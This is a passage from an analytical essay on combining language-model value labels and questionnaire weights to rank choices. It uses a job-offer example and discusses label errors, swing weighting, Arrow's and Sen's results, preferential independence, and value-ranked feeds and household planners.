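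Two studies also found a bias towards openness to change. In the confusion study, the models' labels overstated the share of this group by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. In Milkova and Rudnev's study of Russian posts, GPT-4 assigned openness to about 10% of the posts that experts had placed in self-transcendence or conservation, and assigned none of the groups the experts had chosen. Experts read posts about wanting to be healthy as concern for security, while GPT-4 seemed to read them as self-improvement. It also seemed to treat descriptions of emotional struggle as personal growth. A model with this bias might give "decline and stay" credit for self-direction merely because the description emphasizes how hard the decision was.

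Running a model several times does not remove a bias that it repeats each time. Milkova and Rudnev ran GPT-4 five times on each post, and its answers agreed with one another (average kappa 0.65) more than the experts' did. But even when all five runs found a value, most of the experts agreed in only 58% of cases on average. A system that accepts the labels that recur in nearly every run, as Zhu and colleagues' does, can therefore accept consistent mistakes.

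### How label errors change a ranking

In the running example, a small error can change the first choice. Taking the job now (A) has a weighted sum of 0.24, and asking for a later start (C) has 0.22. If A's benevolence score changes from −0.6 to −0.7, its total falls by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, to 0.20. C then ranks first, and A ties with D for second.

In general, an error of *e* in one score changes the action's total by *w* × *e*, where *w* is the weight of the value. To erase A's lead of 0.02 over C, an error in one of A's scores would have to be:

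- 0.05 on benevolence (weight 0.4)
- 0.07 on self-direction (weight 0.3)
- 0.10 on achievement (weight 0.2)
- 0.20 on security (weight 0.1)

Labels on the person's most important values therefore need to be the most accurate. GPT-4o's average error of 0.95 on the 0-to-6 scale would be about 0.16 on a scale where full support is 1. The comparison is loose because social media posts are not descriptions of decisions, but it suggests an error of 0.05 would be common.

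Suppose every score in the table has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.15. The difference between two totals then has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(2 × (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²)), or about 0.12. The labels would put the top two actions, A and C, in the right order only 57% of the time, which is little better than chance. They would correctly order the best and worst actions, A and B, whose totals are 0.14 apart, 89% of the time.

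Coarse labels can change the order even when the model makes no mistakes. The table below rounds every score in the running example to the nearest 0.5, the smallest step that Han and colleagues' five labels allow.

| Action | Benevolence | Self-direction | Achievement | Security | Original total | Total after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the job now | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
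| B: decline and stay | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C: ask for a later start | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| D: decline, ask again next year | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

B moves from last place to second, while C loses most of its small benefits and falls to last place, level with D. A stays first, but the first choice changes under the other rules. With a floor of −0.5 on every value, A is no longer below the floor, so it replaces C as the first choice. Under strict priority with a tolerance of 0.1, B now leads D by 0.5 on benevolence, so they no longer count as tied and B replaces D.

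Under plain strict priority, label errors on values other than benevolence can affect the ranking only when actions tie on benevolence. But an error of just over 0.1 in a benevolence label is enough to put D ahead of B, and the labels for the other values cannot correct it.

The effect of confusing two values depends on the ranking rule. If a model assigns a score *s* to the wrong value, a weighted sum changes by *s* × (weight of the wrong value − weight of the right value). The mistake is harmless if the person cares equally about both values, which is more likely for neighbours on the circle than for opposites. Strict priority lacks this protection, because a benefit wrongly assigned to a neighbour of the most important value counts only if the actions tie on the most important value.

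Many of these errors do little harm in a social media feed, where a few misplaced posts appear among dozens of others. Someone deciding about a job will probably act on the first recommendation, so a single wrong label can matter much more.

### Whose reading should the labels match?

Because agreement between people is low, it is also unclear whether labels should follow the consensus or the judgement of the person who will use the ranking. Epstein and colleagues favour the user's judgement. They argue that a post often has no single correct label and that people with different backgrounds can reasonably see different values in it.

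The case for using personal labels to rank actions is strongest when people mean different things by a value. Suppose two people have the same value profile, but one thinks caring for a parent means being there and the other thinks it mainly means providing money. For the second person, taking the job now might score −0.2 on benevolence instead of the consensus −0.6, bringing its total to 0.40, far ahead of every other option. Using the consensus score would combine this person's weight for benevolence with somebody else's idea of it.

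People also connect the same value with different actions. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite evidence that people in many countries value environmental protection, but that Brazilians may associate it with saving water and Britons with recycling. A consensus therefore depends on who takes part. Epstein and colleagues collected ratings only from Americans. Even among them, personalisation improved the predictions more for men and for Republicans, perhaps because the consensus labels fitted those groups less well.

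However, personal labels can count the same priority twice. Epstein and colleagues found that, for eight of the nineteen values, how strongly a person holds the value predicts whether they see it in a post. The eight are dominance, resources, achievement, stimulation, both kinds of self-direction, and both kinds of security. They suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read.

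If people do the same with actions, a strong priority would raise both the weight and the action's score. In the running example, someone who prizes independence might score asking for a later start (C) at 0.4 on self-direction, where others would score it at 0.3. C's total would then rise to 0.25, just above A's, even though the self-direction weight of 0.3 already reflects how much the person values independence.

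The finding means that a closer match with the user's own labels is not always an improvement. It doesn't prove that these readings are mistaken, since someone who cares about independence may be better at noticing it.

Personal labels can also reflect wishful thinking. Whether the parent will manage alone after the operation is a question of fact, and a user eager to take the job may underestimate the harm. Matching the user's judgement more closely would then make the ranking worse by their own standards. The user's view should count most on what a value means to them, and less on what an action will cause. But they may also know facts about the consequences that the model doesn't, such as whether a sibling lives nearby.

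A reasonable system would start with consensus labels and ask the user about the scores that could change the order. The 25 calibration questions target the posts people disagree about most, which is useful for predicting thousands of ratings but less so for a single decision. For the job offer, the system should first ask how taking the job now would affect the parent, since a change of more than 0.05 in that score is enough to put C first. It should ask separately what would happen to the parent and how much that would matter as a failure of care, so that the user can correct a fact without changing what they mean by benevolence.

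## What must the numbers mean before they can be combined?

Even if every label in the running example is exactly right, taking the job now (A) comes first in the weighted sum only if the weights mean what the calculation requires. The weights in a sum set how much one unit of benevolence counts relative to one unit of achievement. Value questionnaires instead measure how important each goal is to a person in general.

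### Importance and exchange rates

A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between values, but the items in the PVQ-RR mention no specific choices or amounts. With weights of 0.4 for benevolence and 0.2 for achievement, a gain of 0.1 on benevolence makes up for a loss of 0.2 on achievement. People who fill in the questionnaire are never asked whether they would accept that trade.

A value's general importance to someone can differ from its exchange rate with other values without any inconsistency. Someone may care far more about family than about money and still refuse to fly home for every Sunday lunch, because one lunch does little for the family and the flight costs a lot.

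An exchange rate also depends on the units. If benevolence scores ran from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1, every score would be ten times as large. The weight would then have to fall from 0.4 to 0.04 to keep the ranking the same, even though the person's answers about importance would not change.

A programmer could easily make this mistake while tidying up the score table, by giving the worst action on each value a 0 and the best a 1, with the others in proportion. If the weights stay at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the totals become 0.55 for D, 0.53 for C, and 0.50 for both A and B. The former winner is now joint last, although the person and the actions are the same. The meaning of the weights has changed, because each one now measures the importance of the whole distance from the worst action to the best, which is 1.4 of the old units for benevolence but only 0.8 for security.

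### Swing weighting

Decision analysts can obtain exchange rates through a technique called swing weighting. In *SMARTS and SMARTER*, Edwards and Barron (1994) built it into a simple method for valuing options with several attributes. The UK government's guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* explains that swing weights take account of both the relative importance of a criterion and the gap between the best and worst options on it.

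For the job offer, the person would imagine an option that is as bad on each value as the worst of the four actions on that value. They would then choose the value they would most like to raise to the level of the best action on that value. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the person rates the other swings in comparison. Dividing each swing's points by its size gives points per unit, and dividing each of these figures by their sum gives weights that add up to 1.

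| Value | Worst and best scores | Size of swing | Points | Points per unit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | −0.6 and 0.8 | 1.4 | 100 | 71 | 0.4 |
| Self-direction | −0.6 and 1.0 | 1.6 | 86 | 54 | 0.3 |
| Achievement | −0.5 and 1.0 | 1.5 | 54 | 36 | 0.2 |
| Security | −0.2 and 0.6 | 0.8 | 14 | 18 | 0.1 |

The points in the table are the answers that fit the weights used so far. A real person would need descriptions instead of scores. For benevolence, the swing might run from a parent who has to recover without help to a parent whose child visits every day.

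The swing on a value is the difference between the best and worst available actions on that value, so it changes when the options change. Suppose the employer insists on an answer next month, which rules out taking the job now. The remaining actions differ by only 0.6 on benevolence but by 0.9 on self-direction. With the same weights per unit, the benevolence swing is worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the self-direction swing is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The person should now choose to improve self-direction first, even though each unit of benevolence still matters more to them. If they keep choosing benevolence just because family comes first, they are reporting how important it is to them in general rather than how much this swing matters.

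The technique requires someone to describe the swings for each decision, which is reasonable for a job offer but not for hundreds of posts in a feed. A sum also assumes preferential independence, meaning that the trade-off between two values does not depend on how the action scores on the others.

### Turning importance into weights

A system that has only questionnaire results must convert them somehow, and the obvious conversions lead to different rankings.

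Centred scores could be used as weights, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system already multiplies relevance ratings by them. In the running example, subtracting the average weight of 0.25 gives centred weights of 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. The totals become 0.05 for D, 0.025 for B, 0.02 for C and −0.06 for A, so A drops from first to last.

A little algebra shows why. Write *w̄* for the average weight. The centred total of an action *a* is the sum over all values of (*w*ᵥ − *w̄*) × *s*(*a*, *v*), which separates into two parts:

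centred total of *a* = weighted sum of *a* − *w̄* × (sum of *a*'s scores on all values)

A's scores add up to 1.2, so centring takes 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30 off its original total of 0.24. B's scores add up to 0.3, so B loses 0.075. Centring takes more away from actions that promote the person's values more overall.

The negative weights cause this. Achievement is of below-average importance to this person, so its weight is negative and A's perfect score on it lowers A's total. The harm A does to security raises A's total, because a negative score times a negative weight is positive. Suppose the employer promises in writing to consider the person again next year, which raises D's security score from 0.4 to 0.7 and changes nothing else. This improvement lowers D's centred total to 0.005 and moves D from first place to third.

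A negative weight would make sense for a value the person rejects, but a negative centred score does not show that they reject it. This person would still prefer more security to less.

Adding a constant *k* to every centred weight can make them all positive, but it also adds *k* times the sum of an action's scores to that action's total, so the choice of *k* affects the ranking. D comes first if *k* is below 0.15, C if it is between 0.15 and 0.2, and A if it is above 0.2. The original weights correspond to *k* = 0.25.

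The questionnaire can't determine *k*, because its scale has no agreed point at which a value has no importance. Schwartz's answers run from 1 to 6, but 0 to 5 would have worked equally well. Centring subtracts each person's average answer to make people comparable, but the choice between A, C and D depends on that average.

Raw ratings have the opposite problem. Suppose the person's raw scores are 5.5 for benevolence, 5 for self-direction, 4.5 for achievement and 4 for security. Dividing each score by their sum gives weights of 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21, so the least important value gets almost three quarters of the weight of the most important one. A now wins by 0.08 instead of 0.02, whereas centred scores from the same answers put it last.

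A more cautious approach uses only the order of the values. Many sets of weights fit the order benevolence, self-direction, achievement, security, and rank-order-centroid weights are the average of them all. For four values, averaging the four most extreme sets gives the same result. The table shows each action's total under each set.

| Weights | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on benevolence | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
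| Equal on the first two values | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Equal on the first three | 0.47 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Equal on all four | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Average of the four sets | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The average weights of 0.521, 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063 put D first, C just ahead of B, and A last. The method avoids reading too much into the questionnaire's numbers, but it replaces them with a guess about the person. Each of the four actions comes first under some set of weights with the same order. For example, weights of about 0.46, 0.32, 0.18 and 0.04 put C first. When the possible weights give such different results, asking a swing question is more useful than improving the formula.

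### Values as voters

Using only the order of the actions on each value would avoid the need for exchange rates, which are hard to get. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied the same problem of combining rankings for voters in 1951. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) applies Arrow's work to scientists who compare theories by accuracy, simplicity and other criteria, treating each criterion as a voter. A single person's values can be treated the same way.

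Arrow proposed four conditions for a reasonable rule. For one person's values, they are as follows:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule returns a ranking whatever the order of the actions on each value.
- **Weak Pareto:** an action that is better than another on every value ranks above it.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the ranking of two actions depends only on which of them is better on each value, so a third action makes no difference.
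- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no value on which being better always puts an action ahead overall.

Arrow proved that, with three or more actions, no rule can satisfy all four conditions and always return a consistent ranking.

If we prefer whichever action is better on more values, our preferences can be circular. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, describes an engineer who compares four designs, *a* to *d*, by weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost. Design *a* is better than *b* on weight and cost, *b* is better than *d* on weight and power-to-weight ratio, and *d* is better than *a* on power-to-weight ratio and cost. Each of these three designs loses to another on two of the three criteria, so none of them comes first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem*, Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that comparing options this way explains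 why people in experiments often had circular preferences.

The Borda count avoids circles by giving each action points for its position on each value and adding them up. But other actions can then affect how two actions compare by changing the number of places between the two. The rescaled table from earlier has a similar flaw. With all four actions available, C beats A by 0.528 to 0.500. If the person rules out B, the worst and best scores change, and A beats C by 0.500 to 0.498.

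Centred weights fail the Pareto condition. They add up to zero, so raising an action's score by the same amount on every value leaves its total unchanged.

Strict priority satisfies the first three conditions but makes the most important value a dictator. Okasha calls it a "serial" dictatorship, because the other criteria still break ties. Dictatorship is less objectionable here than in politics, since a person who lets benevolence decide does not override anyone else's wishes. Okasha notes that a strict empiricist might accept a similar rule in science, with fit to the data always coming first. He objects that the rule requires a complete order of the remaining criteria, and that the theory that best fits the data is not always the best theory, because scientific data contain random errors. Both objections also apply to ranking actions, because questionnaires leave some values tied and labels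 contain errors.

Treating values as voters also makes the result depend on how finely the list divides them. Universalism and achievement have one vote each on Schwartz's original list of ten values, but on his list of nineteen, universalism has three and achievement still has one. Gaertner suggests counting an important criterion more than once, but this brings back the question of how much more it should count.

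In the running example, choosing the voting rule more carefully doesn't help, because two of the values rank the actions in the reverse order of the other two. Majority voting ties every pair of actions, and the Borda count gives all four actions ten points. Weighting the votes by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 doesn't break the ties, because each side has half the total weight.

### Does the theorem apply within one person?

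Several writers have extended the theorem from societies to individuals. Arrow himself did so for industrial decisions in a 1986 book with Hervé Raynaud, and Steedman and Krause published a chapter that year on the theorem and the "individual decision-taker". The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that the theorem does not apply to moral values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her reason is that a moral criterion can rank two given actions in only one way, whereas a voter can change their mind about two candidates. If so, requiring a rule to handle every possible order would make it cover cases that can't occur.

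The philosopher Michael Morreau later made a similar objection to Okasha's argument about science. If one theory is simpler than another, he argues, it could not have been less simple than the other. By contrast, which theory fits the data better depends on what the data turn out to be.

Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts that some criteria are fixed in this way but denies that this removes the threat. Arrow's first condition is stronger than his proof needs, because the impossibility also holds for many narrower ranges of cases. Okasha says he doesn't know whether it holds when one criterion is fixed and another is free to vary. The economist John Weymark gave him a partial answer for two criteria that never produce ties. A rule satisfying the other conditions exists, but any three theories include at least one pair for which one criterion alone determines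 the result.

Personal values seem to include both kinds of case. Lying to a friend could hardly score better on honesty than telling the truth. But whether taking the job now is worse for benevolence than asking for a later start depends, for example, on whether a sibling can look after the parent. A builder also has to choose the rule before knowing which decisions people will bring to it. Hurley's objection therefore narrows the range of cases but does not show that the rest are harmless.

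Schwartz's circle does not necessarily narrow it further, because the circle describes tendencies, and an action like C can promote opposing values together. If promoting benevolence always meant harming achievement, the order of the actions on one value would be the reverse of the order on the other. Okasha considers a trade-off of this kind between simplicity and accuracy, and points out that such a restriction need not make a good rule possible.

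Gaertner reports a similar dispute in engineering. Maarten Franssen applies the theorem directly to an engineer with several criteria, while Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson deny that it applies. Scott and Antonsson argue that engineering preferences usually have a single peak: designs get steadily worse the further they are from an ideal. Majority voting can work if the designs can be arranged in one order that gives every criterion a single peak. Gaertner offers his four designs as a counterexample because they have no such order.

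Another version of the theorem uses one fixed table of scores and avoids Hurley's objection because it involves no changes of order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's archived entry *Arrow's Theorem* describes this version's central condition, single-profile neutrality. If the values that favour *x* over *y* are exactly those that favour *z* over *w*, and the values that favour *y* over *x* are exactly those that favour *w* over *z*, the rule must rank the two pairs alike.

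This condition allows only three results in the running example. B is better than D on benevolence and security and worse on the other two values. The same is true of D compared with C, and of C compared with A. A neutral rule that uses only these orders must therefore rank them B, D, C, A, or in the exact reverse order, or tie all four. Neither of the compromises, C and D, can come first alone.

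Critics reject the condition because it ignores relevant differences between the pairs. The encyclopedia gives the example of Peter and Paul, one very rich and the other very poor. Each prefers having more money, so the pattern of preferences is the same whether money is transferred from rich to poor or from poor to rich, but the two transfers are not equally good. Similarly, in the job offer example, B is better than D on benevolence by 0.1, while C is better than A by 0.8. Treating these differences as equivalent is unreasonable, but a rule can distinguish them only if it uses their sizes.

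### What better measurement permits

The economist Amartya Sen examined how much more information a rule needs by asking which changes to the numbers would leave their meaning the same. If only the order of the actions on each value is meaningful, A's self-direction score could be 0.35 instead of 1.0, since A would still be the best action on that value. But A's weighted sum would fall from 0.24 to 0.045, and A would drop from first to last. A weighted sum therefore uses information that the orders do not contain.

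Knowing the size of the differences on each value separately is still not enough to combine the scores. Suppose the benevolence scores have no fixed unit, so doubling them all would be equally correct. Doubling them would make the totals 0.48 for D, 0.42 for B, 0.30 for C and 0 for A. Sen found that an equivalent of Arrow's impossibility remains unless the scores are also comparable with one another, which for a single person means comparable across values.

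Some new rules become possible if levels are comparable across values, meaning that it makes sense to say A violates benevolence (−0.6) more severely than B violates achievement (−0.5). The person can then rank actions by their worst scores, similar to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging a society by its worst-off members. This puts C first at 0.1 and D second at −0.3, with A and B tied at −0.6. Setting a single floor of −0.5 for every value also requires comparable levels, but setting separate floors does not if the person describes what would be unacceptable on each value.

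Levels on different values are comparable only if the labeller applies the same standard to each value. Giving every value a scale from −1 to 1 is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about grades such as "good" and "poor". If all voters use the grades in the same way, ranking candidates by their median grade satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions. If voters may have different thresholds for the grades, the grades contain no more information than each voter's ranking of the candidates, and a close relative of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies.

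Han and colleagues' five labels could serve as common grades for values. But if a language model applies "strongly opposes" more readily for tradition than for achievement, a rule based on levels will treat that difference in standards as a difference between the actions. In philosophy of science, Gaertner and Nicolas Wüthrich (2016) proposed a shared set of verdicts for comparing theories, and *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) continues this work.

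A weighted sum requires comparable units across values, but not comparable levels. Action *a* ranks above action *b* if the sum of *w*ᵥ × (*s*(*a*, *v*) − *s*(*b*, *v*)) over all values is positive. Adding 5 to every benevolence score leaves the differences unchanged, so each scale can start at any number. Doubling only the benevolence scores can change the ranking unless the benevolence weight is halved, so a weight has meaning only relative to the unit of its scale.

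Okasha discusses another method, which needs no common unit. If each criterion has a true zero and no score is negative, percentage changes are comparable across criteria. A rule can then multiply the scores instead of adding them, much as Bayesian statisticians multiply a theory's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Doubling every score on one criterion would multiply all the products by the same factor, so the ranking would not change. However, this method can't be used for mixed actions, because an action's score is negative on any value it violates. Adding a constant to make the scores positive would remove the true zero.

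| What the scores must show | A rule that can use it | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the actions on each value | Strict priority | B |
| The size of differences on each value | Strict priority with a tolerance of 0.1 | D |
| Which of two scores on different values is higher | Ranking by worst score | C |
| How a gain on one value compares with a loss on another | Weighted sum | A |

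The tolerance rule does not contradict Sen's result, because it doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. Several differences that are each too small to count can add up to a difference that is large enough to count.

The main doubt about applying Sen's solution to science is whether anyone can make the comparisons it needs. Okasha admits that it is hard to find a basis for saying that one theory's advantage in simplicity exceeds another's advantage in accuracy. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks that, in most cases of interest, scientists can only rank theories by each criterion and cannot compare those rankings across criteria.

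Values are easier to compare when they all belong to one person, because that person can make the comparison. In a swing question, they say whether they would rather improve their parent's recovery or their own freedom to choose, each by a stated amount. The answer provides the comparable units that a weighted sum needs. If the answer is uncertain, or the person can't give one, precise weights would misrepresent their values.

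Even complete answers would not settle which rule to use. Okasha reaches the same conclusion about choosing between scientific theories, where better measurement solves Arrow's problem of having no acceptable rule but leaves too many to choose from. Economists have found further conditions that single out particular rules for societies, such as maximising total welfare or helping the worst-off, but Okasha doubts that these conditions could be defended for choosing between theories. The choice of rule for personal values likewise depends on whether a large enough gain on one value should make up for any loss on another.

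## What does a weighted sum assume?

In the weighted sum for the job offer, the four values contribute these amounts to each action's total:

| Action | Benevolence | Self-direction | Achievement | Security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the job now | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| C: ask for a later start | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| D: decline, ask again next year | 0.28 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
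| B: decline and stay | 0.32 | −0.18 | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

A ranks first although it is the worst action for the value this person cares about most. Compared with C, it loses 0.32 on benevolence and 0.03 on security but gains 0.21 on self-direction and 0.16 on achievement, so its total is 0.02 higher.

A weighted sum puts no limit on compensation, which means making up for a bad score on one value with good scores on others. Suppose a fifth action had the worst possible score on benevolence, −1, and perfect scores on the other three values. Its total would be −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.20, equal to D's and well above B's. Even the worst harm to the parent therefore doesn't rule an action out if its other scores are high enough.

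### When the worth of one value depends on another

A weighted sum assumes preferential independence, meaning that the trade-off between two values doesn't depend on the others. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives the example of a house buyer who would like a park or a swimming pool nearby. She might accept twenty extra minutes of travel a day for a pool if there is no park, but only five if there is one. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it gives the pool the same number of points in both cases.

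A weighted sum assumes that when two actions have the same scores on some of the values, the person's preference between them depends only on the other values. Changing the shared scores in the same way for both actions must therefore never reverse the preference. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) repeats the standard result that, with three or more values, some sum of separate scores represents the person's preferences if and only if this condition holds for every way of dividing the values into two groups.

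Personal values can fail the test too. Someone considering freelance work might value the freedom only if they have enough savings to use it. They would give up some time with their family for more independence if they had those savings, but not otherwise. Their trade-off between self-direction and benevolence then depends on security, so no fixed weights for the three values can represent their preferences.

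Morton's remedy is to look for a more basic aim behind the two criteria. The house buyer wants somewhere to exercise, so a single criterion for exercise can replace the park and the pool. Merging could also work for neighbouring values such as caring and dependability, which Schwartz originally treated as one. It is less promising for self-direction and security, because they are different aims that affect each other.

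Smith and Dyer point out a second assumption, which they think many analysts overlook. Analysts who score each criterion separately also assume that the scores measure strength of preference, meaning how big an improvement the person sees in going from one level to another. In the argument that led to their paper, Dyer told Smith that preferential independence isn't enough to justify a weighted sum, because it guarantees only that a correct one exists.

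In their example, a person values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a factor for how much the person can consume. These preferences satisfy preferential independence, and adding the logarithms of the three factors represents them correctly. But if an analyst asks which quality of life is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, while the midpoint in the correct sum is 0.447. To find that number, the person would have to balance quality against years of life in two comparisons at once.

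The error matters because the natural answers lead to a sum that misranks lives. With consumption fixed, this person is indifferent between 4 years in full health and 16 years at quality 0.5, since 1 × √4 and 0.5 × √16 both equal 2. They are also indifferent between 9 years in full health and 36 years at quality 0.5, which are both worth 3. A sum of quality and the square root of years cannot reproduce both judgements, because half a unit of quality would have to be worth 2 units on the square-root scale in the first case and 3 in the second.

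Like this analyst, a language model that labels actions one value at a time scores benevolence without considering any trade-off with achievement. Adding its scores therefore assumes that the size of an improvement on one value does not depend on the others. Some economists doubt that people can judge such sizes. Smith and Dyer cite Mark Machina, who wrote that if someone asked him to compare the strength of two preferences, he would ask what the question meant. No choice between two actions would show which preference was stronger.

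### Balanced actions that no weights select

Even when both assumptions hold, some compromises can never rank first under a sum of straight scores. Suppose the employer would delay the start by only a week, so that asking for a later start scores just 0.1 on both benevolence and achievement. The other two values and action D are left out to keep the arithmetic short. Taking the job now scores −0.6 on benevolence and 1.0 on achievement, and staying scores 0.8 and −0.5. No action beats another on both values.

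| Weight of benevolence | Weight of achievement | Take the job now | Decline and stay | Ask for a later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | **0.36** | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.20** | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 | **0.28** | 0.10 |

Taking the job beats the later start whenever benevolence has a weight below about 0.56, and staying beats the later start whenever that weight is above about 0.46. These ranges overlap, so the weighted sum never ranks the later start first, even if the person cares equally about both values and wants above all a compromise that avoids badly violating either.

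A weighted sum always gives the average of two actions a total between their own totals. The average of taking the job and staying is 0.1 on benevolence and 0.25 on achievement. The later start equals this average on benevolence and falls short of it on achievement, so at least one of taking the job and staying must have a higher total. The comparison with an average makes less sense for a job, which nobody can half take, than for a social media feed, where a mixture of posts about family and posts about success gives the reader some of each.

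Morton notes the same possibility in choosing a house, where an option can be unbeaten on every criterion taken together and still not come first under any weights. In the full running example, C only just escapes this fate. If the other three weights keep their proportions of 3 to 2 to 1, the weight of benevolence determines the winner as follows:

| Weight of benevolence | First choice |
|---|---|
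| Below 0.415 | A: take the job now |
| 0.415 to 0.423 | C: ask for a later start |
| 0.423 to 0.70 | D: decline, ask again next year |
| Above 0.70 | B: decline and stay |

A weighted sum can favour compromises more if the scores on each value follow a curve before they are weighted. For example, Morton's house buyer minds a £40,000 price rise much more at £180,000, where it lowers the score by 50 points out of 100, than at £120,000, where it lowers the score by about 30.

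For the shortened job example, we could replace each score *s* by √((*s* + 1)/2). This runs from 0 for the worst possible score to 1 for the best, and it rises fastest near the bottom, so severe violations weigh more heavily. With equal weights, the later start then ranks first with 0.742, and both alternatives get 0.724. The rule is still a weighted sum and still allows compensation. But choosing the curve's shape requires a further judgement about the person, which neither the questionnaire nor the labels provide.

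### A weighted sum in a social media feed

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use a plain weighted sum to rank posts. Users give each of the nineteen values a weight from −1 to 1. The system multiplies a post's score on each value by the user's weight for that value, adds the products (a dot product), and sorts the posts by total, keeping the platform's order for ties. If tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.25, a score of 4 on personal security counts as much as a score of 1 on tradition.

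Negative weights cause less trouble here than with centred scores, because a user who sets dominance to −1 has actually asked to see less of it.

The researchers considered a strict order of values but rejected it because Schwartz holds that the trade-offs among all the relevant values represent people better than their top priorities alone. They chose linear weights because these are common in commercial ranking systems and easy to interpret. Schwartz's argument is a good reason to let several values count, but it does not show that they should be added together.

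Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that linear weights cannot express preferences for particular combinations. For instance, a user might want to see caring and societal security only in political posts. Preferential independence fails for this user, and no setting of the nineteen sliders would produce the feed they want.

In the first of the two recognition experiments, the system ranked about 270 posts by one of the values the participant had rated highest in the questionnaire, and showed the top twenty beside the platform's own top twenty. The 141 participants picked the feed ranked by the value in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Some values were much easier to recognise than others, with a rate of 93.8% for following rules but only 47.1% for not upsetting other people.

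These results support the labels but provide no evidence for adding values together. The chosen value had a weight of 1 and the others 0, so the system had nothing to combine. A strict order with the same value at the top would have produced the same feed, except among tied posts.

The second experiment is more relevant because its 250 participants set the weights themselves. Some could move only one slider, some up to five, and some all nineteen. They recognised their feed in 72.6% of trials if they had moved one slider and in 61.5% if they had moved more. Among those who moved more than one, the number of sliders moved made no significant difference to recognition.

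The researchers think that people found it harder to reason about several values at once. Compensation may also have contributed, because a post can reach the top of the feed by scoring highly on one chosen value and zero on the rest. A user who asked for both caring and tradition might then see very little tradition. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Recognition also depends on the feed used for comparison. In a follow-up, 69 people compared their feed with a random shuffle of the same posts. Those who could move all nineteen sliders recognised their feed in 69.4% of trials, compared with 61.0% in the earlier test against the platform's feed. The researchers suggest that the platform's ranking may already reflect some of the users' values, which would make it harder to tell apart from their own feed.

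The recognition test is not evidence that a weighted sum is the right rule, because nobody compared the sum with another rule that used the same weights. A strict order of values might do better on the test. If caring came first, nearly every post at the top would strongly express caring, and the feed would be easy to identify even if the user wanted a balance. A fairer test would be to show people two feeds built from the same weights by different rules and ask which they prefer.

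The sliders also provide some evidence on whether questionnaire scores can serve as weights. Among the 47 participants who could move every slider, the correlation between a person's settings and their questionnaire scores averaged 0.39. This correlation is modest, perhaps partly because people don't always want to read about what they value. In a separate interview study, one participant cared about nature but turned that slider down, saying that people on Twitter would "amplify the worst part of it".

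### Household plans and diminishing returns

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a weighted sum to whole plans. Its system, ValuePlanner, decides what an agent in a simulated home should do when nobody has given it a task. The agent has a weight for each of seven values, adapted from Schwartz's ten to suit someone living alone. A language model proposes a series of goals, such as making coffee or tidying a room, and a second one criticises the proposal. A conventional planning program then works out the physical steps.

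To score a finished plan, another language model goes through it step by step and rates the gain or loss on each value from −10 to 10. The total is:

value of a plan = sum over all steps and values of (weight of the value × gain on the value at that step)

The evaluating model must rate the gains without considering the agent's weights, which ordinary code applies afterwards. This guards against counting a priority twice.

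A simple sum over steps would reward pointless repetition. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.6 to stewardship, which includes keeping the home in order, and 0.4 to enrichment. If wiping a table always scores 5 on stewardship and reading a book scores 6 on enrichment, wiping the same table three times totals 9.0, while wiping it once and then reading totals 5.4.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tell the evaluator to apply diminishing returns, so that repeating an action gains less each time. If the second and third wipes gain only 1 and 0, the repetitive plan is worth 3.6 and the varied one ranks higher. The evaluator must also rate each step given the situation the earlier steps have created. For example, reading in a dark room gains less than reading after turning on the light.

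Including the interactions between steps in the scores makes the rule more flexible without changing the formula. However, returns don't diminish at a fixed rate. The evaluator decides which actions are similar and how much less the repeated ones are worth, so part of the ranking rule is now a language model's judgement. The adjustment also covers only interactions between actions, not between values, so the weights would still be wrong if the agent cared about one value only when another was satisfied.

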